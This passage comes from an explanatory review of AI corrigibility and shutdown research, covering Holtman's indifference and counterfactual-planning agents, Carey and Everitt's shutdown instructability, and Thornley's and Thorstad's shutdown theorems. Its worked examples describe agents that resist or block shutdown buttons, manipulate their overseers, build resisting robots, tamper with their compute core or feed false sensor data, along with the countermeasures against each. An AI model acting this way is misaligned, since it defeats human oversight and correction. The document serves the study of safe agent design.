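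The safety properties depend on how the designers build the predictor:

$$P(i'p'X' \mid ipX, a) = \begin{cases} P^I(i' \mid ipX, a)\; P^X(X' \mid X, a) & \text{if } p' = i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The zero in the second line satisfies the record condition. $P^X$ does not take $i$ or $p$ as an input, so it also satisfies the shielding condition. The learning system can fill in $P^I$ and $P^X$ in any way, but it cannot change this structure, so both conditions hold inside the learned model from the first step, even if its predictions are random.

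The second property then also holds for the agent in the real world, even if the real terminal violates the record condition, for instance by sending random values for $p$. A wrong $p$ changes the compensation in the present step, but by the same amount for every action. However, Holtman suspects that some learning systems would make more prediction errors with such a terminal.

The first property holds only in a weaker form. The agent acts like the same learner with a permanent payload, including that learner's mistakes, rather than like an agent that knows its world. A new agent could be indifferent to the terminal and still build hardly any cars. Holtman thinks one could prove that the agent's actions approach the best possible ones as it learns, given further assumptions about the world and the learning system, but he left that proof for later. He expects people to train such an agent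 in a simulator before letting it run a real factory, where it would keep learning.

The second property concerns only how the agent calculates, so it can hold from the moment people switch the agent on. By contrast, an agent cannot reliably follow a rule against breaking vases until it has learned which of its movements break them. Because indifference concerns only how the agent calculates, it does not prevent accidents. Holtman notes in his 2021 paper that an agent could still damage its own safety mechanisms by mispredicting the effect of an action or by exploring at random.

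Indifference also covers only people's use of the terminal. Designers might add a penalty for uncertainty to the payload, so that the agent gathers information and avoids gambles that make production erratic. This would give the agent a reason to make people more predictable in everything else they do that affects the factory. Holtman compares this to road safety engineering, which works by making drivers more predictable, but he warns that the agent might apply more pressure than is compatible with human freedom or dignity. People could then change the penalty through the terminal.

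### Model-free learners

A model-free learner has no explicit predictor, so designers would have nothing to impose the two conditions on. If they gave it the container function as its reward, it would still learn from the results of its earlier actions. It might learn to reverse updates because they moved it out of situations in which it had learned to earn rewards.

The distinction may become less sharp in very capable systems. *General agents need world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of simple tasks must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, even if it wasn't trained to build one. But Holtman's design requires that engineers can run the model with a payload of their choice and exclude certain inputs from it. A model that a neural network has learned implicitly doesn't automatically allow this.

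Model-free learners may be able to use a method from *Corrigibility Transformation* that resembles Holtman's first property. It lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, and scores each action by the reward the agent would expect under its original goal if it refused. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10, or 9 if the agent unplugs the off switch first. The agent gets these amounts whether or not it refuses updates, plus a small bonus, say 0.1, if it accepts them. Its best choice is to finish the task, leave the switch alone and accept updates, for a total of 10.1. The agent looks only one step ahead, so it gives no weight to what happens after its goal changes.

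The method shares a weakness with Holtman's in that it depends on refusal having no bad consequences for the agent. If people attacked the agent for refusing an update, as they do in the second toy world, the predicted reward would reflect the attack, and the agent could again gain by discouraging people from sending updates.

### Planning in a deliberately altered model

In the second half of 2019, Holtman began trying to draw compensated agents as causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how states, actions and rewards affect one another. This was harder than he had expected. His best diagram of the 2020 agent was just as accurate for an agent with no compensation, so it left out the feature that made the agent safe. After abandoning several other notations, he stopped using compensation terms and drew two diagrams for each agent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) presents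 this method.

One diagram shows the *learning world*, in which the agent acts and collects observations. The other shows the *planning world*, a model that the compute core rebuilds at every step from the current state, the learned predictor and a reward function. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and performs it in the learning world. In *counterfactual planning*, designers deliberately make the planning world differ from the real one, whereas an ordinary planner makes it as accurate as it can.

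Holtman illustrates this with a paperclip factory whose payload gives 1 for each new paperclip. In each step, the agent can either make 10 paperclips or upload a payload that gives $10^{10000}$ per step regardless of what happens.

| Action | Reward in this step | Next step, accurate planning world | Next step, altered planning world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | At most 10 | At most 10 |
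| Upload the huge payload | 0 | $10^{10000}$ | At most 10 |

With an accurate planning world, the agent uploads the huge payload. If people stood in its way, it would fight them even with only a 1% chance of winning. In the altered planning world, the payload in force when the agent makes its plan scores every future step. The terminal signal can still change, but no reward depends on it. Uploading the huge payload would gain the agent nothing and lose it 10 paperclips, so it makes paperclips instead.

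This change redraws a few arrows in the diagram. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a *path to value* runs through it, which is a chain of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through that thing, to a reward. If there is no such path, the agent is indifferent in an exact sense. Designers could replace the rule that governs this part of the planning world with any other rule without changing the agent's expected utility. They can create indifference by finding every path to value through the terminal signal and deleting or rerouting its arrows. Deleting all the rewards would also make the agent indifferent to the signal, but it would be indifferent to everything else too, and useless.

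According to Holtman, this agent behaves exactly like the 2020 agent, although it has no compensation term. By the first property, the compensated agent already acts as if its payload will never change, so designers can get the same behavior by having an agent plan in a world where the payload never changes. The 2020 paper came close to this idea when it stated, without proof, that replacing the learned prediction of the terminal signal with a fixed assumption that the signal stays the same would not change the agent's behavior.

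The same method yields a stop button. In the planning world, pressing the button does not stop the agent, so it has no direct reason to prevent a press. Holtman adds limits on the agent's running time and on the utility it expects in the planning world. The utility limit would stop an agent whose power had suddenly grown through greater intelligence or more resources.

### The people in the planning world

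Counterfactual planning also gives clearer terms for describing the lobbying in the second toy world. The modeled people in the planning world have a terminal that does not work, and they attack the factory when they discover this. The real agent lobbies real people because of this attack, even though it occurs only in the agent's plans.

A stop button can create a similar indirect incentive. An agent built to make paperclips might consider threatening to kill everyone in its planning world unless they help it. The modeled people, like real people, would try to press the button before giving in, so the threat is more likely to work if the agent first blocks access to the button. The agent has no reason to try this if it predicts that its overseers will always reach the button in time. But if it finds a plan with a good chance of success, it may start carrying it out in the real world.

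Holtman also notes that an accurate learned planning world may include an unintended representation of the agent's own compute core. This does not restore the direct incentive to control the terminal, because the designers' rule for scoring the future ignores later signals. However, the model could learn that the machinery follows the represented core's commands, and then ignore the action the agent is trying to evaluate. It could fit all past observations perfectly, because the core did issue every past command, but it would be useless for comparing actions. Holtman expects random exploration and a preference for simpler models to prevent this in most cases.

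Engineers who can read and edit the planning world could also give the people in it powerful weapons or allies that real people lack, so that the agent expects to lose any fight over resources. Holtman warns that this could make an agent with an input terminal more dangerous. The people in its planning world may attack because their terminal does not work, and an agent that expects a stronger attack has more reason to prevent it by manipulating real people. He thinks it would be easier to remove some of people's real weapons from the planning world instead, so that the agent makes no plans to deal with them.

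## 2020 to 2023: What the proofs leave out

Holtman's learning agent is indifferent to its input terminal in every environment that his model can describe. This includes whichever environment is closest to the real one, so the proof doesn't require anyone to estimate what the real one is like. But the model's environments leave out the compute core, the hardware and software that hold the agent's goal and choose its actions. In the 2020 model, nothing that happens in the world can damage the core. A real core stops behaving like the one in the proof if it loses power, if an attacker corrupts it, or if the agent itself sends a robot to tamper with it.

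Holtman sees two ways to narrow such a gap. Researchers can make the model more realistic, as he did when he gave the agent a learning system and limited memory, or engineers can build the machine so that it stays close to the model. He worked out an example of the second approach for the core.

### A building for the compute core

Loss of power is the easier problem. Engineers can give the core and the most important sensors and actuators backup power that lasts until the agent completes the shutdown procedure in its payload. But the agent may redesign its factory over time, and somebody then has to keep the procedure up to date.

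Holtman places the core in a separate building some distance from the car factory to protect it from damage, and puts the input terminal even further away. Long cables, mostly underground, connect the core to the terminal and to the factory's sensors and machines. The agent also controls general-purpose mobile robots by radio, and it could drive one into the core building.

Five meters of mostly empty space surround the core. Sensors on the core's surface monitor this zone. If an object enters, they alert human responders and report the breach to the agent as an ordinary observation. Every payload includes a penalty for a breach, and the agent takes no random exploratory actions during a breach. The same measures work against human intruders.

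An agent whose payload rewards the number of cars that a sensor reports might attack its own core to falsify the report. It could also dig up the sensor's cable and feed in false data. Encryption would prevent this, but the agent could still insert false data in the sensor or the core. The 2019 agent had no such option because Holtman assumed that its sensors were accurate. A learning agent might never consider attacking its core if it has learned a model in which no physical event can affect the core, but designers can hardly count on that.

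### How large the penalty should be

Holtman limits what the agent could gain from false data by capping the production reward:

$$\min\Bigl(C,\ \sum_{v} v\,P(\text{cars built} = v)\Bigr)$$

The sum is the agent's estimate of how many cars it has just built, and $C$ is twice the number the designers expect it to build per step over the next few months. They then make the breach penalty large enough to cancel the highest total the capped reward can reach.

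An agent that builds ten cars per step, gets a reward of 1 for each and has $\gamma$ = 0.9 can expect a total discounted reward of 100 from honest production. If reward is capped at $C$ = 20 per step, false data can raise this total to at most 20 + 18 + 16.2 + … = 200, so the designers set the penalty at 200. An attack that triggers the penalty is then worth at most 0, and the agent does better by building cars. Without the cap, a false report of a million cars per step would be worth 10 million, and no fixed penalty could offset every number the agent might report.

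Holtman warned in 2019 that an enormous penalty would make the agent spend its resources defending the core against very unlikely events instead of building cars.

A penalty of 200 deters the agent only if it expects to trigger the sensors. If it puts the chance of triggering them at $q$, an attack is worth 200 − 200$q$, which is more than honest production whenever $q$ is below one half. Holtman therefore suggests a decoy, a button inside the factory with its own safety zone and the same type of sensors. The payload offers a high reward for pressing the button undetected, and any press shuts the agent down. Designers set the rewards so that an agent that can evade the sensors does better by going for the button first. The decoy works only if the agent's method of evading the sensors works in both zones.

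The sensor that counts the cars needs a safety zone too. Even then, the agent could stage a scene in front of the sensor that looks like newly built cars. Holtman has no general remedy, but people who discover such a loophole can use the input terminal to close it. The compensation term reduces the agent's incentive to stop them from discovering it.

### A robot with pink polka dots

The agent also has to predict the penalty correctly. Holtman imagines a plan in which the agent paints pink polka dots on a robot, drives it into the core building and tampers with the core to raise the reported number of cars. As a side effect, the tampering corrupts the agent's software, so the indifference that Holtman proved no longer holds. A few steps later, the corrupted software blows up the factory and kills several people nearby.

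The agent has no record of what the breach sensors report when a polka-dotted robot enters, so its learning system has to extrapolate from similar cases. Suppose it does this badly and predicts only a 0.027% chance of a penalty for each step the robot spends in the building. In Holtman's timetable, the robot is there for about seven steps before the software fails. With the numbers above, the agent expects a penalty of roughly 7 × 0.00027 × 200 = 0.4, while the false data could gain it up to 100, so it starts painting the robot. The penalty would have to be about 53,000 to deter this agent, and even larger if the agent's estimate were lower.

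The radar detects the robot as soon as it enters, despite the dots. An average learning system would use this new evidence to raise the 0.027%. The disaster happens only if the system fails to correct itself in time. Holtman considers such a failure unlikely in any commercially viable system, since predicting that a radar will detect a robot looks easy compared with the predictions a self-driving car has to make.

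He expects the risk from more ordinary mistakes to be harder to estimate. Suppose the agent changes some equipment to speed up production and doesn't predict that this will start a runaway process that blows up the factory 20 minutes later. Nothing has touched the core, and the agent is still indifferent to its terminal. Engineers can simulate robots entering a building, and the physics may be simple enough to calculate part of the risk directly. They would find it much harder to simulate every change an inventive agent might make to its equipment. If the agent works with people instead of machines, the people learn from the agent while it learns from them, which makes simulation even less reliable.

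### Who decides that five meters is enough

No theorem shows that five meters is enough, or that the cap should be twice the expected output. Holtman compares these choices to the safety factor of 3 in bridge building. Engineers use manufacturers' data on steel and past weather records to help set that factor, but they cannot reliably estimate the risk from oscillations by analysis or by running many simulations. Holtman expects the feedback between a learning agent and people to be even harder to deal with.

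Someone still has to choose a number, and in established fields engineers do so within what Holtman calls a safety culture, the shared written and unwritten rules for making safety decisions when science alone gives no clear answer. These rules specify which simulations and tests a design must pass and where experts may rely partly on gut feeling. They also reflect values. For example, car engineers accept more deaths per kilometer than aircraft engineers do, and some safety cultures focus more on limiting liability than on keeping people safe.

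Holtman offers no such rules for AGI agents. He thinks an academic paper may identify a problem that science cannot cleanly solve, but should not then recommend a particular solution. Engineers, however, must eventually either ship a design or abandon it. He doubts that a single safety culture for AGI will develop, and expects existing industries to adapt their own rules instead.

Holtman notes that safety cultures sometimes change in response to disasters caused by earlier practices. The comparison with bridges is weak on this point because an AGI agent's first serious failure may be irreversible.

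### Agents that are part of their world

Holtman treats the difference between the modelled core and the physical core as an engineering problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, think it also shows that the theory of rational action is incomplete. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is inside the world she is trying to influence. Alexei can affect the game only through the controller, he can hold all of it in his mind, and nothing in the game can change his brain. Emmy has no controller with a fixed set of buttons, she is too small to store an accurate model of the world, she can alter herself, and she is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her.

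Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and find dualistic assumptions throughout the best current theories. The MDPs in the corrigibility proofs are also dualistic, because they have a fixed set of actions and a decision maker that the world cannot damage.

An agent like Emmy can go wrong even when choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose a program knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it proved the statement "if I take the $5, I get 5, and if I take the $10, I get 0", it would take the $5 and get 5. The second half of the statement would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. The program can prove this about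 itself, and by Löb's theorem, a statement is provable if one can prove that a proof of it would make it true. If the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agents in the corrigibility proofs avoid this problem because their model specifies a result for every action, including actions they will never take. An agent that reasons about itself as part of the world would need another way to work out what would happen if it acted differently. Compensation terms depend on such reasoning even more than ordinary planning does, because they refer to futures in which the agent acts on a goal it does not have.

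Learning also becomes harder to analyze. AIXI, an idealized agent, considers every environment that a computer could simulate and learns which of them fit its observations. No computer can run AIXI, so an environment that contains another AIXI is not among those it considers, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. Theorems that assume the agent considers the true environment no longer apply in that case.

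Holtman calls Demski and Garrabrant's agenda highly speculative, because it requires breakthroughs on old puzzles about self-reference before it can make risks easier to manage. He prefers to connect his safety layer to established mathematics and engineering. This seems reasonable for a factory controller, since walls, sensors and well-chosen penalties can keep the controller close to the dualistic model. These measures would do much less to contain an agent that rewrites its own planning software or runs copies of itself on computers with no safety zone around them. Demski and Garrabrant list corrigibility as an open problem for one such case, in which an agent builds a more intelligent successor and wants it to accept later changes.

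### A dispute over the word "corrigible"

Holtman claimed in the abstract of his 2019 paper that his safety layer adds corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced agents. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read the paper, wrote in an online discussion that he would be very surprised if it fulfilled such claims. Alex Turner, first author of the 2019 paper on power-seeking, read about six pages and objected that Holtman called an agent corrigible when he meant that it had a formal property that might correspond to corrigible behavior in some situations. In his own work, Turner writes "POWER" in capitals for the quantity in his theorems and argues separately that it is a reasonable stand-in for power in the ordinary sense.

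Turner thought the formal property assumed a known environment in which designers can identify when someone presses the button. He doubted that anyone knows how to do this reliably for an advanced agent. An agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 from its off switch has no obvious way to distinguish people pressing the switch from a rock falling on it. Turner also saw corrigibility as a way of thinking, in which an agent recognizes that its motivation may have flaws it cannot fix and therefore defers to people. He considered indifference to a button necessary for this but not sufficient.

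Holtman replied that Turner's description was broadly correct, and asked why anyone would expect anything else from a mathematical paper. He had used "corrigible" as shorthand for six stated properties, five of them from Soares and colleagues, and the abstract limited the result to a large set of non-hostile universes. He did not think anyone could prove an agent safe under all circumstances, but he offered a way to lower the risk.

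Holtman wanted the rock to stop the agent because he did not trust any learning system to tell people from rocks in every future emergency. He accepted that an accidental stop would sometimes cause inconvenience. He advised against building an agent that rebuilds its entire reasoning system from the ground up, unless there are massive breakthroughs.

Holtman and Turner also disagreed about testing. Holtman suggested testing an agent under the conditions in which it will work and then keeping those conditions the same. Turner answered that people might not survive the tests, and that keeping the conditions the same sounded like pausing the world forever. Holtman was thinking on a smaller scale, of a paperclip factory with barriers that contain the agent and block radically new technology, and with overseers who are not afraid to use a kill switch.

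The argument about the word matters less than the one about the agents, and Holtman has since tried to avoid the word in his papers. His answer about the rock is a sensible design choice, but it deals only with unwanted stops. Even if an agent is completely indifferent to its button, the people in charge of it may not realize that they should press it.

### People who know when to ask

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) presents a formal model of shutdown. An AI system makes a first decision $D_1$, a human makes a request $H$, and the system makes a second decision $D_2$. The system then either shuts down ($S$ = 0) or keeps running ($S$ = 1), and the human receives utility $U$, where 0 is neutral. The 2015 model also places the shutdown button between two decisions, but it does not include the human's utility. Carey and Everitt separate the decision to stop from the shutdown itself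 because a system that has built unstoppable sub-agents may decide to stop but fail to shut down.

They call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the system shuts down if the human requests it, $P(S=0 \mid \text{do}(H=0)) = 1$. The "do" means that the request comes from outside the model, so the condition also covers requests that the human would not normally make.
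- **Vigilance:** the human requests a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would be worse off on average if the system carried on. They may also request one when it is unnecessary. The system must act in a way that ensures this vigilance.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down does no harm on average, $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$, where $U_{S=0}$ is the human's utility if the system shuts down.

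Without caution, a system could make itself indispensable. For example, it could arrange things so that letting it run is worth −5 to the human and shutting it down is worth −20. A vigilant human would then leave it running, so the system would never have to disobey.

Together, the three conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks for a shutdown and the system obeys, so the human gets the value of a shutdown. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The human's expected utility is therefore at least that of always shutting down, which the caution condition requires to be at least 0.

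The running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The conversation is worth 1 to half of its users and −1 to the other half. Without manipulation, users ask the chatbot to stop exactly when the conversation is bad for them. If the chatbot manipulates them, they instead ask it to stop exactly when the conversation is good for them.

| The chatbot's policy | Users who benefit | Users who do not | Average |
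|---|---|---|---|
| Does not manipulate, obeys | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Manipulates, obeys | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Manipulates, does the opposite of each request | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The chatbot in the second row obeys every request and still does harm, so obedience alone is not enough. The chatbot in the last row does as much good as the one in the first row because it works out what users want and ignores what they say. But if users came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot in the last row would be worth −1 to them, and they would be better off without it.

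Turner suggested in 2020 that people want corrigible agents because such agents do not obstruct them, meaning that people do at least as well with the agent on as they would with it off, even if their values change. Carey and Everitt proved a version of this. A system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the human's values and behavior that leaves the human as vigilant as before. If it fails in either respect, even rarely, that failure can be arbitrarily harmful, depending on the human's values.

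The definition still permits some manipulation. For example, a system could manipulate people into giving it more computing power if it also cured cancer and left them better off overall. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on the particular human, because the same system might leave one overseer vigilant and another not. The definition concerns what a system does, whereas Soares and colleagues were partly concerned with what an agent attempts to do. This focus on behavior makes the definition easier to test on trained models, whose aims nobody can observe directly.

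### When indifference is enough

Carey and Everitt then asked when the compensation term from 2015 produces such a system. They found four conditions that are sufficient together:

1. Whatever first decision is best for the normal goal, on the assumption that no shutdown request comes, leaves the human vigilant.
2. That decision also leaves the system able to shut down, along with any sub-agents.
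3. Whatever the system does, there is some chance that the human requests a shutdown and some chance that they do not.
4. Whatever the system does, shutting it down does no harm on average.

If the shutdown goal also includes a large enough penalty for continuing to run after a shutdown request, the system is shutdown instructable in a weaker sense, meaning it has to obey only requests that can occur under its policy.

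These demanding conditions require that work on the normal goal never happens to mislead the human, never produces an unstoppable sub-agent and never makes a shutdown harmful. If they hold, the compensated system obeys. The construction software from 2015 violates the second condition because it ignores the stop button, which makes it slightly quicker to write.

*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, needs less. It builds on the counterfactual idea that Soares and colleagues had considered, and maximizes

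$$\mathbb{E}[R_N \mid \text{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}[R_S \mid \text{do}(H=0)]$$

The system plans for both requests as if its actions could not influence which one comes. In the construction example, software that ignores the button scores 10 − 1,000 = −990, and software that obeys it scores 9.99 + 0 = 9.99, so the system writes the software that obeys. It is now enough that some obedient policy exists. But the system still has no reason to keep the human well informed, so Carey and Everitt again have to assume vigilance.

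Their counterexample shows how both methods can fail. The human wants the system to keep running in half of all cases and to shut down in the other half. Without manipulation, they always ask for what they want. If the system manipulates them, they fail to ask for a shutdown in half of the cases where they want one. Manipulation also earns the system a bonus under its normal goal, and this bonus can be arbitrarily small.

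The formulas in the paper's appendix do not match this description, but if running is worth 1 to a human who wants it and −3 to one who does not, the result is the −1/4 that the paper states:

| | Human wants it running | Human wants a shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Manipulation | 1 | −3 half the time, otherwise 0 | −1/4 |

The compensated system manipulates the human to get the bonus. It gains nothing by preventing a shutdown request and obeys every request, but the human would be better off if it always shut down. A causally indifferent system does the same. Holtman's 2019 agent would too, because it acts as if it had only the normal goal until somebody presses the button, and an agent with only that goal would take the bonus. These designs remove the incentive to manipulate people into pressing or not pressing the button, but people can lose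 control just as easily when a system manipulates them for another purpose.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that imposes the three conditions directly. It maximizes the system's reward but considers only policies that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. If any such policy exists, the one it selects is shutdown instructable by definition. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility $U$. Designers who could write that function down could build a system that maximizes it, and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

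In practice, designers would have to approximate these conditions. Carey and Everitt suggest that AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the human, and that designers could train a system to explain the consequences of its plans. They also suggest that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could help detect lies. For caution, designers could penalize large or irreversible effects without knowing exactly what the human values. Obedience does not require knowledge of human values either, but designers would have to define shutdown for a system that runs an electricity network or has passed its work on to other agents. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short because their theorem requires vigilance with probability one, and they leave open how close to that a system must come to be safe.

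## 2023 to 2026: Theorems about shutdown and designs without compensation

Every compensation term so far has had some flaw, but this doesn't show whether the difficulty lies in the formulas or in the task itself. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) instead lists general properties that an agent might have and proves what they imply about how it treats its shutdown button. A designer who wants an agent to leave the button alone must ensure that it lacks at least one of these properties.

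### Three theorems about preferences

Thornley's agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These options change only the probability of a press, not what happens after a press or without one. The first theorem has six conditions:

1. The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do then.
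3. It cares about the results of interfering with the button, not about the act itself.
4. It doesn't mind if probability moves between prospects that it finds equally good.
5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
6. If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one.

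Take an agent that looks for facts. It will find five more if nobody presses the button and none if somebody does.

| Action | Chance of five facts | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 50% |
| Try to prevent a press | 90% | 10% |
| Try to cause a press | 10% | 90% |

The sixth condition implies that the agent tries to prevent the button press. The argument does not use utilities. It requires only that the agent prefers five facts to none, so it also covers agents that do not maximize expected utility, which the 2015 theorems did not cover.

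This result does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem shows that a useful agent will rarely lack one. The theorem also assumes *completeness*, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Suppose the agent finds a short run with three facts exactly as good as a long run with four. It must then prefer a long run with five facts to the short run with three. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. If both kinds of run can yield anything from zero to five facts, there are 36 pairs of a short and a long run, and the agent has a preference in at least 30 of them.

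The third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to interfere with its shutdown. A patient agent will give up 50 facts now to find 101 in the next step. If the agent is also indifferent to an empty step being added before a shutdown, it will give up the same 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. Designers usually want patient agents, but the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent shutdown.

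In these terms, Armstrong's compensation drops the first condition. How much the agent values being switched off depends on what it could otherwise have achieved, so a new option in one branch changes how it ranks the other. Thornley finds this approach somewhat promising but points to the failures that Soares and colleagues described.

Designers could instead drop the third condition by training the agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable. An agent that has learned not to block a person's way to the button might still build a decoy button, hide its behavior or get another agent to do the blocking. Even a general dislike of interfering might be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain.

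### What a request changes

David Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks such results need substantial further assumptions to support the fear that people could not stop an AI that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

He first takes up the general argument that staying on helps with almost any goal. An agent can have several goals, and staying on may serve one and harm another. A robot that wants both to play chess and to respect people's wishes loses something by resisting them, so anyone making the argument has to specify what the agent values and how much. Arguing that the agent would cause a catastrophe requires even more detail, because a catastrophe would itself defeat many goals. Counting goals one at a time therefore cannot settle what an agent with a mixture of them will do, though this doesn't refute the calculation for an agent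 that cares only about chess.

Thorstad illustrates his objection to Thornley's theorem with a dog that has picked up something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. The theorem covers only what the agent prefers before anyone has asked it for anything, and Thorstad argues that a request can change those preferences in two ways.

A shutdown request is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose an agent values carrying on at 10, shutting down at 4 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, carrying on is worth 9.99 − 1 = 8.99, so it prefers to carry on. If a request raises its estimate to 1%, carrying on is worth 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, so it prefers to shut down. The six conditions hold in both cases.

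Asking an agent not to touch a button may also stop it from meeting the third condition. An agent that respects people's wishes may not otherwise care whether it touched the button, but it may care whether it defied a request.

Both replies assume that the agent cares about what people care about. In the example, an agent that valued the catastrophe at 0 would still value carrying on at 9.9 after the request. Thorstad accepts this, but thinks that anyone who expects an agent to be so indifferent should argue for it. He sees a large gap between claiming that agents will not always do what people want and claiming that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

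His reply works better after a shutdown request has arrived than before. An agent that obeys every request but would rather keep running has a reason to stop people from making one, and Thornley's theorem then applies to the request instead of the button. An agent that treats requests as useful evidence has less reason to prevent them.

Thorstad also rejects an assumption behind a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that after training, an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have done well in training. In a new situation, if the agent is patient enough, a function that favors shutdown can be turned into one that disfavors it by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to shut down. Thorstad objects that trained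 systems carry lessons over to new cases, and expects a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake to leave an albino snake alone too, even if it has never encountered one.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's own remedy, proposed in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to drop completeness by training agents to have preferences only between runs that have the same number of steps before shutdown. Such an agent may prefer three paperclips to two if both runs last one step, but it has no preference between any one-step run and any two-step run.

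Having no preference between a short run and a long run is different from finding them equally good. Someone who finds tea and coffee equally good will choose the coffee if it comes with a dollar. The agent still has no preference after such an improvement. For example, it chooses at random between one paperclip in a short run and one in a long run, and still does so if the long run yields a hundred.

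Outside training, an agent would rarely choose a length directly. Even if it resists, somebody might still switch it off early, so every length has some probability whichever option it chooses. Thornley derives the agent's behavior here from further conditions that a competent agent should meet. For example, a customer with no preference among the flavors on an ice cream shop's prize wheel will not bribe the seller to make one more likely. Likewise, an agent with no preference among lengths should not give anything up to change their probabilities, a property Thornley calls *neutrality*.

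In the paper's main example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow a shutdown, or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it runs for one step | 1 (90% likely) | 0 (10% likely) |
| Paperclips if it runs for two steps | 3 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average will resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options within each row, finds that resisting loses a paperclip in both rows, and allows the shutdown. Thornley proves that a neutral agent allows shutdown whenever, for every way of resisting, there is some way of allowing the shutdown that is better at one length and no worse at any other. The proof also assumes that the agent never picks an option when it prefers another available one.

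Comparing rows does not always settle the matter. An agent might earn 1 dollar now and nothing later, or invest and earn 3 dollars in the second step if it is still running. Earning now is better in a one-step run and investing is better in a two-step run. For such cases, Thornley derives a stronger rule. The agent chooses option $X$ over option $Y$ if

$$\sum_i u_i(X_i) > \sum_i u_i(Y_i)$$

where $u_i(X_i)$ is the expected utility of $X$ given that the agent runs for $i$ steps. Earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. An ordinary maximizer would multiply each term by the probability of that length, which depends on the option. The neutral agent leaves these probabilities out, so it behaves as if it could not influence when it will stop.

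Armstrong's and Holtman's agents behave as if nobody will ever stop them. Thornley considers this an important difference from the neutral agent, which still gives weight to runs that end early. The neutral agent therefore has some reason to prepare for a shutdown and to avoid investments that a shutdown would waste. Its rule resembles Taylor's causal indifference, which also sums over the cases using weights that the agent cannot change.

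Designers can set these weights in training by scaling each $u_i$, so that an extra dollar in a long run counts, say, half as much as one in a short run. But the weights then stay fixed, so if the agent learns that people will almost certainly switch it off tomorrow, it will keep investing by the old weights, much like Holtman's factory agent before the button press.

### What neutrality costs

A neutral agent can still block its shutdown button by accident, for instance by building a factory over it because the site is convenient. Thornley proposes giving the agent several shutdown buttons in different places. This should help against accidents, since the agent has no incentive to look for all of them.

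The agent can also have a motive to resist if it would learn about its own power by succeeding. Suppose that in the example above, an agent that resists and survives the first step takes this as evidence that it is powerful and expects to make 10 paperclips in the second. With equal weights, resisting is worth 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown is worth 1 + 3, so it resists. Thornley answers that succeeding with hardly any effort would be even stronger evidence of power. If the agent expects 11 paperclips after a token effort, it makes only that effort, which in Thornley's numbers lowers the chance of an early shutdown from 90% to 89.99%. This reply depends on the agent drawing exactly these inferences.

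In a new version of the 2015 gamble, an agent has earned 2 dollars by the end of its second step, and a coin toss decides whether it can earn 3 more in a third. If the coin lands in the agent's favor, people will probably shut it down before the third step. The agent can build a robot in advance that resists the shutdown only in that case.

| | Average if it runs for two steps | Average if it runs for three steps | Sum |
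|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Free robot | 2 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| Robot costing 1 dollar | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 |

The robot moves more of the lucky cases into the three-step run without changing the coin's odds, just as the mechanical arm in the 2015 example moved more of the unlucky cases into the run where the button is pressed. The agent builds the robot if it costs less than about 42 cents. Thornley expects commitments of this kind to take substantial resources in practice, and expects the agent to choose the method that takes the least. People are likely to notice that method because hiding it would take extra effort.

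Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents perform badly even when nothing goes wrong. He considers a game that lasts two steps unless the player presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button if that lets it collect more coins. An agent that chooses the game's length at random takes the short game half the time, even if the long one offers a hundred times as many coins. Thornley would answer the point about randomness by saying that agents outside training face options that leave every length possible, so they have a definite rule to follow.

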